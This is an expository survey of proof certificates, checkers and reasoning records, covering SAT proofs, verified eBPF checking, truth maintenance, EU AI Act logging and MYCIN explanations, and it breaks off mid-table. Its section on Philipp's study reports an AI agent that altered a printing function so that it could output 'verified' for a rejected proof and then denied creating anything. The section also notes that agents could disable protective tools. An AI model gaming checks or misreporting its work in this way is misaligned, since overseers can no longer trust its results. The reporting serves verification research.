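The best-known test of these methods concerns Pythagorean triples, which are whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5 with a² + b² = c². The question was whether the positive whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. A computer can check the division for 7,824 in a second, but the DRAT proof that no division exists for 7,825 takes up almost 200 terabytes.

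They divided the problem into a million cases and solved it in about two days on 800 processor cores, using about 35,000 hours of processor time. Checking took another 16,000 hours. They had estimated that the solver's standard settings would take 300,000 hours, so they tuned several numerical constants in the search by hand.

The full proof was too big to share, even compressed to 14 terabytes, so Heule and colleagues published 68 gigabytes of data that describe how they split up the cases. Anyone can use this data to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours and then check it. A complete check must also include two further proofs, one showing that the initial simplification of the formula was valid and another showing that the million cases cover every possibility.

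None of this establishes that the formula expresses the question about triples. That depends on the program that wrote the formula, which is short enough, at 19 lines, for people to inspect. For each triple, the program writes two clauses, one requiring at least one of the three numbers to be in the first group and the other requiring at least one to be in the second.

Later that year, *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) repeated the check with a formally verified checker and GRIT, a predecessor of LRAT that has hints but no RAT steps. Adding hints increased the proof from 175 to 389 terabytes. The checker took 2,608 days of processor time, about four times as long as the original check, although the two checks used different versions of the proof. But it never used more than 67 megabytes of memory, while DRAT-trim used up to 1.59 gigabytes.

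### What certificates cost today

Writing certificates now usually takes little computation, but checking them can take a lot outside SAT. Many optimisation solvers work with pseudo-Boolean constraints such as 2x + y + z ≥ 2, in which true counts as 1 and false as 0. VeriPB is the standard proof format and checker for these solvers.

Three recent solvers of this type come from the hitting-set paper, *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025), and *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025). MaxSAT is the problem of finding values that satisfy as many clauses as possible, and the multi-objective version involves weighing several goals at once. For first-order logic, *Case Study* (2025) measured the prover Vampire, using Dedukti as the checker.

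| Source | Extra time to write the proof | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* | Median 10.7% | Median 5.9 times the solving time |
| *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* | Median 19% | Median 43 times the solving time |
| *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* | At most 3 problems lost to the time limit | About 10 to 30 times the solving time on average |
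| *Case Study* | Average 24.5% | Median 0.006 seconds |

Some cases were much slower than the medians. In the MaxSAT study, a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long with proof logging, and the paper describes the checking time as too high for practical use. Vampire slowed down almost a hundredfold on a few problems, and the slowest Dedukti check took 43 minutes.

Much of this overhead may come from immature software. Koops, Le Berre and colleagues say that pseudo-Boolean logging could previously slow a solver more than tenfold, and that checking could take roughly a thousand times as long as solving. They then rebuilt the tools for two leading solvers. *Practically Feasible Proof Logging for Pseudo-Boolean Optimization* (Koops, 2025) reports that the new logging overhead is usually 10% or less and 50% at worst. The conference paper by Koops, Le Berre and colleagues (2025)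 says logging and checking are now "quite close to the level of SAT solving".

SMT solvers extend SAT solving with theories such as arithmetic, so their certificates must also justify the reasoning about those theories. *Lean-SMT* (2025) compares two checkers for proofs produced by the solver cvc5. Ethos, written in C++, verified 98% of the proofs. Lean-SMT has a small trusted base because it replays the proofs in the proof assistant Lean, and on most problems its checking time was within a factor of ten of Ethos's.

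*PBLean* (2026) defines a checker for VeriPB proofs inside Lean and proves once that the checker is sound. It then runs the checker as compiled code, which avoids replaying every step. An auditor who accepts the result has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

### Verified checkers written by AI agents

A checker can also contain mistakes. Philipp's preprint, dated November 2026, describes an attempt to verify the checkers, with AI agents doing all the programming. He starts from Verus, a tool for verifying Rust programs. Verus turns a program and its specification into SMT queries, and accepts the program if the solver z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for all of them. A bug in z3 can therefore let a faulty program pass, and Philipp expects AI coding agents to find such bugs when they are rewarded for passing.

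In his design, a person decides what to build and reviews the specifications, which the agents are then not allowed to change. No person reviews the code or the proofs. For each type of certificate, the agents first wrote a specification, a soundness proof and a slow reference checker in Isabelle. They then wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus. Each result comes with a list of everything that someone still has to trust.

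Verus relies on z3, so verifying the Rust checkers with Verus alone would be circular. The agents therefore changed z3 to write a certificate with every "unsatisfiable" answer, including the answers it gave while Verus was verifying the Rust checkers. The Isabelle checkers, which do not depend on Verus, then check those certificates as well. For each query, the checker follows the hints back from the contradiction and tests every step the contradiction depends on. If the proof uses an assumption that is not in the query, the result does not count as certified.

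All 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages passed. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate chain of tools handled the other 16, which involved fixed-width binary numbers. Certifying the queries and validating how Verus had produced them took 1,345 seconds, compared with 1,405 seconds for Verus itself. The agents also added certificates to clingo, a solver for answer-set programs, which consist of rules that allow exceptions and choices. Of 15,693 runs that should have produced a proof, 15,662 produced one that both checkers accepted.

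These figures show that the method works on the material it was built for. Three of the packages are the checkers themselves. Of the remaining 17, nine come from an earlier tutorial by Philipp, and an agent wrote the other eight to explore Verus's features before the certificate format existed. Philipp says the results do not predict how much other Verus code the method would cover.

The defects that he found in other people's software are better evidence, because anyone can reproduce them:

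| Program | Type | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| lrat-check | Checker | Accepts an empty clause without hints |
| lrat-trim | Checker | Misuses a clause of the form "x or not x" as a hint |
| DRAT-trim | Checker | Reads −010 as −8 |
| z3 | Solver | Wrong answers about finite sets, and about integer division under unusual settings |
| clasp | Solver | Wrong "unsatisfiable" and wrong optimum for certain rules |
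| Boolector, Bitwuzla | Solvers | Misread nested definitions of a variable |
| Sundance | Solver | Proves a contradiction from statements that the input had withdrawn |

Clauses 1 and 3 of the worked example show the first defect. Making y true satisfies both, yet lrat-check accepts a one-line "proof" that they contradict each other. The short function above would reject this proof because the hints run out before it finds a contradiction. With Sundance, the proof was valid and Philipp's own verified SAT checker accepted it, but the proof refuted a different problem from the one in the input file. No check compared its premises with that file.

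Philipp reported most of these defects on 18 November. Within three days, clasp's developers had fixed both of theirs, z3's developers had closed all three reports, two with fixes, and lrat-trim's developers had confirmed that the latest release was affected. Nobody had yet replied about DRAT-trim. Someone had already reported the lrat-check defect.

The rest of the study relies heavily on one author's account of his own system. All the agents used models from one family, and almost all used Claude Opus 5.5, so an agent reviewing a specification may miss the same errors as the agent that wrote it. Proof assistants limit this risk for the proofs, but nothing comparable protects the specifications or the programs that read the input files. In one case, two of those programs split the same unusual symbol differently, and the system certified a false result. The agents' own tests missed the error,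 which a separate review found.

Philipp also tried to attack the system. The SAT checkers rejected all five forged proofs, but he found six gaps in the tools around them. In one case, an agent had altered the function that prints the result so that it could print "verified" for a rejected proof. The agent then reported that it had created nothing. Philipp closed these gaps, but the protective tools still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could in principle disable them.

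### Proof-carrying code in the Linux kernel

Certificates can also protect a computer from programs written by strangers. In proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee proposed in the 1990s, whoever supplies a program also supplies a proof that it is safe. The computer checks the proof before running the program, so its user does not need to trust the program's author or the tool that found the proof.

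Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel, the core of the operating system. A built-in verifier checks these programs first and rejects some that are safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a program that writes two blocks of data, one after the other, into an 800-byte space. The first block takes up n bytes, with n between 0 and 800, and the second takes up at most 800 − n, so together they always fit. But the verifier tracks the two sizes separately, each as a range from 0 to 800, and concludes that the second block might end at byte 1,600.

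An earlier project, BCF, handles such cases with certificates. The verifier produces a formula for the condition that the program reaches this point and then writes outside the space. A solver outside the kernel tries to refute the formula, and a checker inside the kernel checks the refutation. In the example, the refutation takes 33 steps and 852 bytes. Its central step shows that n + (800 − n) = 800.

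Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs when they tried to verify BCF's checker, which is about 5,000 lines of C. For some steps, the checker accepted whatever equation was in the certificate. One of its algebraic rules holds for ordinary integers but not for 8-bit numbers, where 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. They used this rule to build a 13-step certificate that "refutes" any formula. In their tests, a kernel with BCF's checker accepted forged certificates.

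Their replacement, Keel, uses the same certificates. It accepts a certificate only if the single assumption is the verifier's formula, every step follows from earlier ones, and the last line is a contradiction, which covers all three checks. They proved in Lean that the formula is unsatisfiable whenever Keel accepts a certificate, that this result holds for the C code, that the code is memory-safe, and that its running time grows at most linearly with the length of its input. Without the last guarantee, an attacker could stall the kernel with a small certificate that takes very long to check.

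The kernel gave the same verdict with Keel as with BCF's checker on all 1,588 real program files, so tests on honest certificates would have given little reason to doubt the old checker. Keel was also 1.3 times as fast inside the kernel. An auditor still has to trust the verifier that writes the formula, the C compiler, the 268-line program that prints the C code, and the descriptions of how C, binary arithmetic and the kernel's functions behave. AI tools helped write the proofs and the code, but Lean checked every proof.

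### What a rejection means

If a sound checker accepts a certificate, the claim holds, assuming the trusted base is correct. A rejection means that the certificate does not establish the claim, which may still be true. In the worked refutation, for example, the checker would reject the certificate if step 5 had the hints 1, 3, even though x does follow. The error may be in the solver's reasoning or only in how it wrote down the proof.

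A checker can reject a certificate that has nothing wrong with it. Dedukti ran out of a particular kind of memory on one of Vampire's proofs, then accepted the same proof after a change of settings. Keel may reject a valid certificate because the kernel is temporarily out of memory. Philipp's checkers reject any query that uses a rounding method they do not support. To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs the reason for the rejection as well as the verdict.

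Whether a rejection is safe to act on depends on what the software does in response. If Linux refuses to load a program, the user may lose a harmless program, but the kernel stays protected. If the company's software treated a rejected certificate for authorised(cy) as proof that Cy is an intruder, it would make the same mistake as the search that stopped too early and set off the alarm. To establish that Cy is not authorised, it would need a certificate for that claim, like the set of names that excluded Dan.

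A soundness proof does not limit how often a checker rejects valid certificates. Philipp points out that his SAT specification would allow a hidden trigger that makes the checker reject particular valid proofs. He suggests that reviewers could demand a completeness theorem that defines which proofs the checker must accept.

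## Recording the steps

A checker can examine only what a system has written down. The fullest record is the run log, and the derivation is the part of it that supports the answer. This is the run log of a backward search for authorised(cy) that happens to pick F5 before F3:

| Event | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 1 | Took authorised(cy) as its goal |
| 2 | Tried R1 and found no fact owner(cy) |
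| 3 | Tried R2 with F5, which made authorised(dan) the next goal |
| 4 | Found nothing to support authorised(dan) and gave up on F5 |
| 5 | Tried R2 with F3, which made authorised(ben) the next goal |
| 6 | Tried R1 and found no fact owner(ben) |
| 7 | Tried R2 with F2, which made authorised(ana) the next goal |
| 8 | Concluded authorised(ana) from F1 |
| 9 | Concluded authorised(ben) from event 8 and F2 |
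| 10 | Concluded authorised(cy) from event 9 and F3 |

Events 8 to 10 are the three steps of the derivation. The dead end through F5 (events 3 and 4) belongs only in the log, because Cy's access does not depend on it.

Logs can also contain sound steps that the derivation leaves out. A system that works forward derives authorised(ben) from F2 and then authorised(cy) from F3. It can then apply R2 to authorised(cy) and F4, which gives authorised(ben) again. This step follows the rules but is unnecessary for showing that Cy is authorised.

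An auditor can tell what Cy's access depends on from the derivation alone, but needs the log to answer questions about the search. Some questions require both. For example, if Ana is considering withdrawing F2, the derivation shows that it would no longer support Cy's access, and the log shows whether the system has already found another derivation.

### What an entry must contain

To replay a step months later, an auditor needs five things from its entry. For step 3 of the example, they might look like this:

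| Field | Entry for step 3 | What an auditor cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | authorised(cy) | Whether the system concluded what the other fields support |
| Rule | R2 | Whether the system used an approved rule, or another one that gives the same result |
| Premises | Step 2 and F3 | Where authorised(ben) came from |
| Substitution | x = ben, y = cy | Which instance of the rule the system used, if the premises allow several |
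| Versions | Rules of 3 March, register of 9 May | Whether the rules allowed the step at the time |

The premises field has to cite earlier steps, not just propositions. R2 and the substitution are enough to work out that authorised(ben) was a premise, but not which derivation of it was used. A forward system derives authorised(ben) twice, and the second derivation depends on authorised(cy), which step 3 is supposed to establish. Only a reference to step 2 rules out circular reasoning in step 3.

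Versions are easy to forget because the system doesn't need them to find an answer. If the company decides in June that only owners may delegate, an auditor who replays step 3 with the new R2 will look for owner(ben), fail to find it, and reject a step that was correct in May. If the company loosens a rule, the replay could approve a step that broke the rule in force at the time. The entry can identify the version with a hash, a short value computed from the file's contents that will almost certainly differ if the contents do. A date alone wouldn't show that somebody had edited the old file. The company still has to keep the old files, since nobody can recover a file from its hash.

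### Derivations in TSTP

TPTP, the project behind the standard test problems for theorem provers, provides a common format for their derivations. Its minimum is lower than the one in the table above. It requires only the starting formulas and each derived formula, with references to its parents, the formulas it was derived from. TPTP's *Recording Derivations* lists further details as desirable, including enough information to replay each inference exactly. If a prover records only the minimum, a checker has to reconstruct how each formula follows from its parents, which can require a search.

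The project also maintains TSTP, a library of solutions. *TPTP World Infrastructure for Non-classical Logics* (2025) explains that its maintainers build it by running all the provers in their collection on all the TPTP problems. In this format, the delegation example looks like this:

```
fof(f1, axiom, owner(ana),         file('access.p', f1)).
fof(f2, axiom, delegates(ana,ben), file('access.p', f2)).
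fof(f3, axiom, delegates(ben,cy),  file('access.p', f3)).
fof(r1, axiom, ![X]: (owner(X) => authorised(X)),
    file('access.p', r1)).
fof(r2, axiom, ![X,Y]: ((authorised(X) & delegates(X,Y))
    => authorised(Y)), file('access.p', r2)).
fof(s1, plain, authorised(ana),
    inference(modus_ponens, [status(thm)], [r1,f1])).
fof(s2, plain, authorised(ben),
    inference(modus_ponens, [status(thm)], [r2,s1,f2])).
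fof(s3, plain, authorised(cy),
    inference(modus_ponens, [status(thm)], [r2,s2,f3])).
```

Each entry gives the language (fof stands for first-order form), a name, a role, the formula and its source. According to TPTP's *Annotated Formulae*, the source is usually a file or an inference. An inference entry gives the rule, any useful information and the parents. R2 is listed as a parent because it is a formula in the knowledge base, while the inference rule is modus ponens.

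The status shows how a formula relates to its parents. The value thm means the formula follows from them. Provers that look for a contradiction begin by negating the goal and mark that step cth, because the negated goal contradicts its parent. An auditor who ignored the status could mistake the negated goal for something the system had proved.

The format lets each prover choose its own rule names, so a checker written by someone else may not recognize them. *EKSTRAKTO A tool to reconstruct Dedukti proofs from TSTP files* (2019) describes a program that rebuilds checkable proofs from these files, which the paper calls traces. The program handles only problems in clause form, because every step in their proofs is a logical consequence of earlier ones, which isn't true of problems in full first-order form.

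### Cutting a proof down

TPTP defines a derivation as a directed acyclic graph, whose arrows run from premises to conclusions and never lead back to where they started. The leaves are the input formulas, and the root is the final result. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020) uses arrows that can start from several premises at once, so a single arrow can connect F3 and authorised(ben) to authorised(cy) without suggesting that either premise is enough alone. It also requires a proof to be acyclic. The complete record of the forward run is not, because its arrows lead from authorised(ben) to authorised(cy) and, through F4, back to authorised(ben).

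A program can trace backward from the conclusion to find the parts of a record that the answer depends on, and drop the rest. From s3 it reaches r2, s2 and f3, from s2 it reaches s1 and f2, and from s1 it reaches r1 and f1. It never reaches F4 or F5, so it drops them.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) combines this walk with checking. At each step, its program confirms that the conclusion follows, then removes any listed premises the step doesn't need. If the prover had listed F5 as an extra parent of s3, the program would remove it, because R2, s2 and F3 suffice, and would never visit it. Every remaining step contributes to the conclusion, but a shorter proof may exist. If Ana had also delegated directly to Cy and the prover had gone through Ben, the walk would still go through Ben.

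### When a premise is withdrawn

Records can also help a system while it is running. The matching algorithm Rete does not withdraw Ben's authorisation when Ana withdraws F2, but a truth maintenance system (TMS) can, using the recorded steps. McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990) traces the idea to Jon Doyle's 1978 MIT master's thesis, which describes the TMS as an independent module that maintains beliefs for a problem-solving program.

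The problem solver draws the inferences and sends each one to the TMS as a *justification*, which links a conclusion to its premises. The TMS then works out which conclusions the system should currently accept. De Kleer (1986) stresses in *An Assumption-based TMS* that the TMS treats every proposition as a symbol without internal structure. It therefore cannot check whether R2 fits authorised(ben) and F3, and it stores faulty inferences as well as sound ones, so the steps must be checked separately.

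For the delegation example, a forward run produces four justifications:

| Justification | Conclusion | Premises (apart from R1 and R2) |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | authorised(ana) | F1 |
| J2 | authorised(ben) | authorised(ana), F2 |
| J3 | authorised(cy) | authorised(ben), F3 |
| J4 | authorised(ben) | authorised(cy), F4 |

When Ana withdraws F2, J2 no longer works. A naive program might then check whether each conclusion still has a working justification. J4 still supports Ben's authorisation because Cy is marked as authorised, and J3 still supports Cy's because Ben is. Both would keep their access although no route from Ana remains. The program has made no local mistake, since accepting both conclusions is consistent with all the justifications, but accepting neither is also consistent with them.

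Doyle's system excludes the first possibility by requiring *well-founded* support, which means that each belief's chain of support must lead back to the facts without including that belief. One way to enforce this is to suspend every conclusion whose support ran through the withdrawn fact, and then restore only those with a justification whose premises the system still believes. Withdrawing F2 suspends both Ben's and Cy's authorisations. J4 can restore Ben's only if Cy's is restored first, and J3 can restore Cy's only if Ben's is, so neither is restored and both people lose access.

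F4 still matters, however, if the register also contains F6, Ana's direct delegation to Cy. In that case F6 restores Cy's authorisation, which gives J4 both its premises, so J4 restores Ben's. Ana may have thought that withdrawing F2 would shut Ben out, but he still has access through Cy.

Doyle's justifications can also depend on the absence of a belief. Each has one list of propositions the system must believe and another of propositions it must not believe. If a company lets authorised people open the file unless they are suspended, the first list for Cy's permission would contain authorised(cy) and the second suspended(cy). Entering Cy's suspension then automatically removes the permission. An auditor can see which absence the permission relied on, which a recorded substitution would not show. De Kleer warns that some loops through such absences can make the algorithm run forever, and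 that detecting them takes a lot of computation.

### Tracking sets of assumptions

Doyle's system believes one set of facts at a time. De Kleer wanted to compare several possibilities at once, for instance when looking for the broken part in a circuit. His version gives each conclusion a label containing the smallest sets of assumptions from which it follows. If the entries in the register are the assumptions, the labels are:

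| Conclusion | Label with F1 to F5 | Label with F6 added |
|---|---|---|
| authorised(ana) | {F1} | {F1} |
| authorised(ben) | {F1, F2} | {F1, F2} or {F1, F4, F6} |
| authorised(cy) | {F1, F2, F3} | {F1, F2, F3} or {F1, F6} |

With F1 to F5, J4 would give Ben the set {F1, F2, F3, F4}. The system discards it because the smaller set {F1, F2} is already enough. For the same reason, no circle of justifications can support itself, so de Kleer's system needs no separate test for circles.

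After Ana withdraws F2, the system determines who has access by checking whether any set in a label contains only facts that remain. If F6 is in the register, Cy has access through {F1, F6} and Ben through {F1, F4, F6}, but without F6 neither has access. An auditor can run the same check on last month's register without repeating the search.

The labels also show which facts are indispensable, which a single derivation cannot do. With F6, F1 is in both of Cy's sets but F3 is in only one, so Cy's access depends on Ana's ownership but not on Ben's delegation. The labels reflect only the justifications that the problem solver has already sent, so if it stopped before using F6, Ben's delegation would wrongly appear necessary.

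De Kleer advises against deleting a justification, because the system might have to repair every label. He recommends adding an assumption to any justification that someone may later want to retract, and contradicting that assumption when the time comes. For the company, the assumption could be "version 3 of R2 is in force". When version 4 arrives, all conclusions that relied on version 3 lose their support, but the old justifications stay on file for an auditor.

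The main drawback is the number of possible sets of assumptions. Five assumptions can form 32 sets, and 1,000 can form about 10³⁰¹. De Kleer considers 1,000 assumptions practical because the labels contain only the smallest sets, and he argues that it is hard to construct a problem that forces the system to examine every possible set. Labels can still become very long on large problems.

### Generative Logic

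*Generative Logic* (Sergeev, 2026) describes a system that depends on its records at almost every stage. Sergeev first presented the system in 2025 and has revised it since. It starts from definitions, such as those of the natural numbers and addition, generates conjectures, discards any it finds counterexamples to, and tries to prove the rest.

Like de Kleer's labels, its records show which premises each statement depends on. A conjecture counts as proved only if the proof uses all the conjecture's premises. If the proof uses fewer, the system has proved a stronger statement, and it records that instead. This happened with 7 of the 172 conjectures about basic arithmetic that survived the search for counterexamples.

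At the end of a run, the system cuts the proof history down to the steps each proof needs. It uses the result in three ways:

- It writes a web page for each theorem, on which every step links to its justification. The proof that a number has only one prime factorisation has more than 850 steps, which readers can open and close in blocks.
- A separate verifier checks each step with a test for its type, of which there are 37. It also looks for missing sources and for theorems that depend on each other in a circle.
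- An export program turns each step into a named statement in Lean, with a comment that identifies the original step. It does not look for proofs, so Lean's kernel checks the recorded steps and not a new proof of the same theorem.

Sergeev reports a run that took under six minutes on a laptop. In that run, Lean accepted all 232 exported theorems, with 15,287 steps, in 37 seconds. The verifier made 265,663 checks, most of them on preliminary calculations that are not exported to Lean, and found no errors. These are the developer's own figures.

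Sergeev states that a reader has to trust the system's own compiler as well as Lean and its standard axioms. The compiler translates the exported definitions, and Lean does not check whether they mean the same as the originals. The verifier also starts from the compiler's output and shares some code with the export program. If the compiler mistranslated the definition of a prime, Lean and the verifier could both accept valid proofs about something else. The translated definitions are readable, so an auditor can compare them with the originals one by one.

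All three outputs are based on the shortened proof history, which contains only the steps used to prove theorems. Finding out why 45 of the 172 conjectures remained unproved therefore requires the run log.

### What records cost

A prover can record enough to rebuild its proofs and still solve almost as many problems. In *Case Study*, Vampire proved 7,839 problems without producing proofs, and 5 fewer under the same limit when it recorded the information needed for detailed proofs. Storage can be a bigger problem, because the log of a long search can be many thousands of times as long as the derivation it finds.

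A company can save space by keeping the derivation permanently and the log only for a limited time. If the system is deterministic, the company can also store the input, settings and software version, and regenerate the log when somebody asks for it. But it can easily leave out something that affects the result. Sergeev's system finds the same proofs again only if it also runs on the same kind of processor. On a graphics processor, it proves the same theorems as on an ordinary one, but sometimes in different ways. Searches with a time limit are also hard to repeat, since a faster computer gets further before the limit.

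### Who wrote the log, and when

A derivation is valid if each step is sound and the premises are in the knowledge base, whether the system wrote it during the run or a lawyer wrote it a year later. A run log, however, describes past events, so an entry such as "the system considered F5 and rejected it" can be false even if it is consistent with the rules and the facts in the knowledge base.

This matters when an audit concerns what the system did, not only whether its answer was right. The faulty program that left out half of R2 gave the correct answer for Cy. Its developers could later write a correct derivation of authorised(cy) and present it as the program's reasoning. The derivation would show that Cy was entitled to open the file, but not that the program had checked this before giving Cy access.

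Designers can make omissions harder by choosing which component writes the log. When the search program keeps its own log, a bug in that program can affect both the search and the record. If the kernel instead writes an entry whenever it creates a theorem, every theorem will have one. But the kernel doesn't receive the options that the search program discarded, so recording those still depends on the search program.

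The system can protect existing entries by including in each new entry a hash of the previous one. Deleting events 3 and 4 from the log above would then break the link to event 5. But a person who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes, so the company has to regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider. The deposit shows that the entries it covers existed by that date and have not changed since. It doesn't show that they were true or protect later entries. Hashes also don't help if someone tampers with the program that writes the entries, as an AI agent did with a reporting function in Philipp's study.

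### What Article 12 requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* explains that the logs must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has been substantially modified, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisations that use it.

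The requirement will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I concerns products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices. For high-risk systems under that annex, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

The Act is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.12* lists the minimum contents of logs for these systems: the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list includes no inference rules or premises. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, likewise translates the general requirement into logs of individual outputs, dataset identifiers and run identifiers. These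 would help with the versions field of an entry, but they don't show why a conclusion follows.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, times and errors are not enough to comply when people and AI systems work together. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who is responsible for what, or to human oversight that does not work. It proposes a fuller record of the interaction, though this is still a record of events.

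A log for a rule-based recruitment system might therefore contain the time, the applicant's number, the software version and the result "rejected". That could help a regulator notice that rejections doubled after an update, but nobody could use it to check whether the rules justified a particular rejection. A derivation could settle that question but would not normally show when the system ran or whether a recruiter reviewed the result. Article 12 does not explicitly require a record of premises, rules or substitutions, but it does require traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a regulator might argue that some systems need to record their reasons too.

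## What people can learn from the record

An auditor can replay every step behind Cy's access and still not know why the company lets Ben pass on access that he only received from Ana. The derivation cites the policy, R2, but doesn't include the reason for it. Researchers had the same problem in the 1970s when they tried to make the medical program MYCIN understandable to the physicians and students who used it.

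### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked backward from its goals and asked the physician for facts along the way. Instead of answering a question, the physician could type WHY. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. In response to WHY, it printed the following information:

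- Its current goal was to find the category of the organism.
- It had already established that the organism was gram-negative and rod-shaped, and could grow with or without oxygen.
- Under Rule 37, if the patient had also *not* caught the infection in hospital, there would be strong evidence (a certainty factor of 0.8) that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria.

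Typing WHY again moved the explanation up a level, showing that MYCIN needed the category to identify the organism using Rule 3. HOW moved the explanation down, to the source of a fact. When the physician asked how MYCIN had established that the organism could grow with or without oxygen, it cited Rule 27. For the gram stain, a laboratory test, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered.

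These answers came from a record called the history tree. Each entry listed a goal, the question MYCIN had asked or the rules it had tried to reach that goal, and the reason for any rule's failure. In the run log from the previous section, a WHY at event 7, where the goal is authorised(ana), would return R2, F2 and the higher goal authorised(ben). A second WHY would lead to authorised(cy).

Because MYCIN recorded which rules had failed, physicians could ask about things it had not done. In one consultation, a physician asked whether it had considered that the patient might be receiving steroids. MYCIN replied that Rule 543 could have used this information, but that the patient was already recorded as not receiving them.

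MYCIN could print its rules in English because they were built from about 60 basic functions, each with a template for its English translation. New rules made from the same functions needed no extra text. However, MYCIN could not read the code of its own inference engine. Its programmers had instead written what they knew about the engine into the routines that answered questions. If someone changed the engine without updating those routines, MYCIN could give a wrong explanation based on an accurate record.

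Randall Davis developed much of this for TEIRESIAS, his doctoral project. His WHY command replaced an earlier one for displaying rules, and he added the history tree so that users could follow the reasoning up to the main goal. An expert who disagreed with a conclusion could then trace it back to the rule responsible and correct that rule.

TEIRESIAS also summarised what the rules on a subject had in common, which a user could not learn from any single rule. When a user asked how MYCIN recognised *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, TEIRESIAS reported that the relevant rules generally used the site of the culture, the gram stain and the organism's shape, and that the last two tended to appear together. It then listed five rules for the user to read.

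### What the rules left out

William Clancey tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students through a tutoring program called GUIDON. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article, he reports his surprise at how little MYCIN's explanations could help a student.

One example is a MYCIN rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The drug accumulates in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but the rule includes neither fact. MYCIN could apply the rule correctly and display it on request without containing any reason for it. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule, because a potentially fatal infection is worse than discoloured teeth. An auditor who checked only the derivation would approve the rule's use even when a doctor should break it.

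Another rule links alcoholism to two possible causes of meningitis. It has five conditions:

1. The infection that requires treatment is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

Only the fifth condition of the rule is evidence about which organism is responsible. The first three describe the situation in which the rule applies, and their order affects the order in which MYCIN pursues its goals. The fourth, that the patient is over 17, stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. In a derivation all five appear as premises, so a reader could easily conclude that being over 17 makes these organisms more likely. XCON's rules mixed knowledge and control in a similar way.

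The order of MYCIN's questions could also mislead a student into looking for a medical reason where there was none. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it asked about alcoholism (Rule 535) before steroids (Rule 543).

Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively. Explanations also have no natural stopping point. An explanation of the tetracycline rule, for example, can continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people when it connects with something they already understand, so how much detail it needs depends on who is asking.

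To test this idea, he wrote a program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as parts of a familiar story, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, reproduces and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that organisms from the mouth and throat can reach an alcoholic's lungs and that the patient's defences are weak. The reader still had to know that the organisms can travel through the blood from the lungs to the brain's lining.

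### Recording strategies and reasons

NEOMYCIN, Clancey's reworked version of MYCIN, separated diagnostic strategy from medical knowledge. MYCIN already allowed meta-rules, or rules about which other rules to use. For pelvic abscesses, one meta-rule put rules about Enterobacteriaceae before rules about another group of bacteria. This order followed the principle of considering common causes first, but the meta-rule did not include that principle.

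NEOMYCIN's meta-rules contain no medical terms; one makes the program pursue any unusual causes of the disease it is considering. A separate store of medical knowledge lists certain organisms as unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. When the program investigates one of them, it can cite both the general strategy and the medical fact that made the strategy relevant. Reorganising the rules in this way took many hours of discussion with their original authors, because nobody had recorded what each condition in a rule was for.

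Translating a program's code or trace into English shows users what the program did, but not why that was reasonable. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout pointed out that programmers need to know the reasons when they write the program, but the reasons do not appear in the code. Programmers can write explanations by hand, but may forget to update them when the code changes.

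Swartout's system, XPLAIN, generated the consulting program from a model of medical facts and a set of general principles, and recorded how it derived each part of the program from them. He used it to rebuild part of the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of a heart drug.

Suppose the program reduces the digitalis dose for a patient with high calcium. An ordinary trace would show the calcium level and the instruction to reduce the dose. XPLAIN could add that high calcium and digitalis both make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely, and that the program follows a principle of giving less of a drug when the patient has a condition that adds to its dangers.

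The explanation matches the program because both come from the same source, but that source can be wrong. If the medical model contained a false claim about calcium, XPLAIN would generate a faulty program and a clear explanation of why it was reasonable. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) wrote that his group had once regarded such explanations as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He had come to see them as design rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but do not prove it correct.

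This work led researchers to distinguish three kinds of explanation. For Cy's access, they would answer different questions:

| Kind of explanation | Question | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
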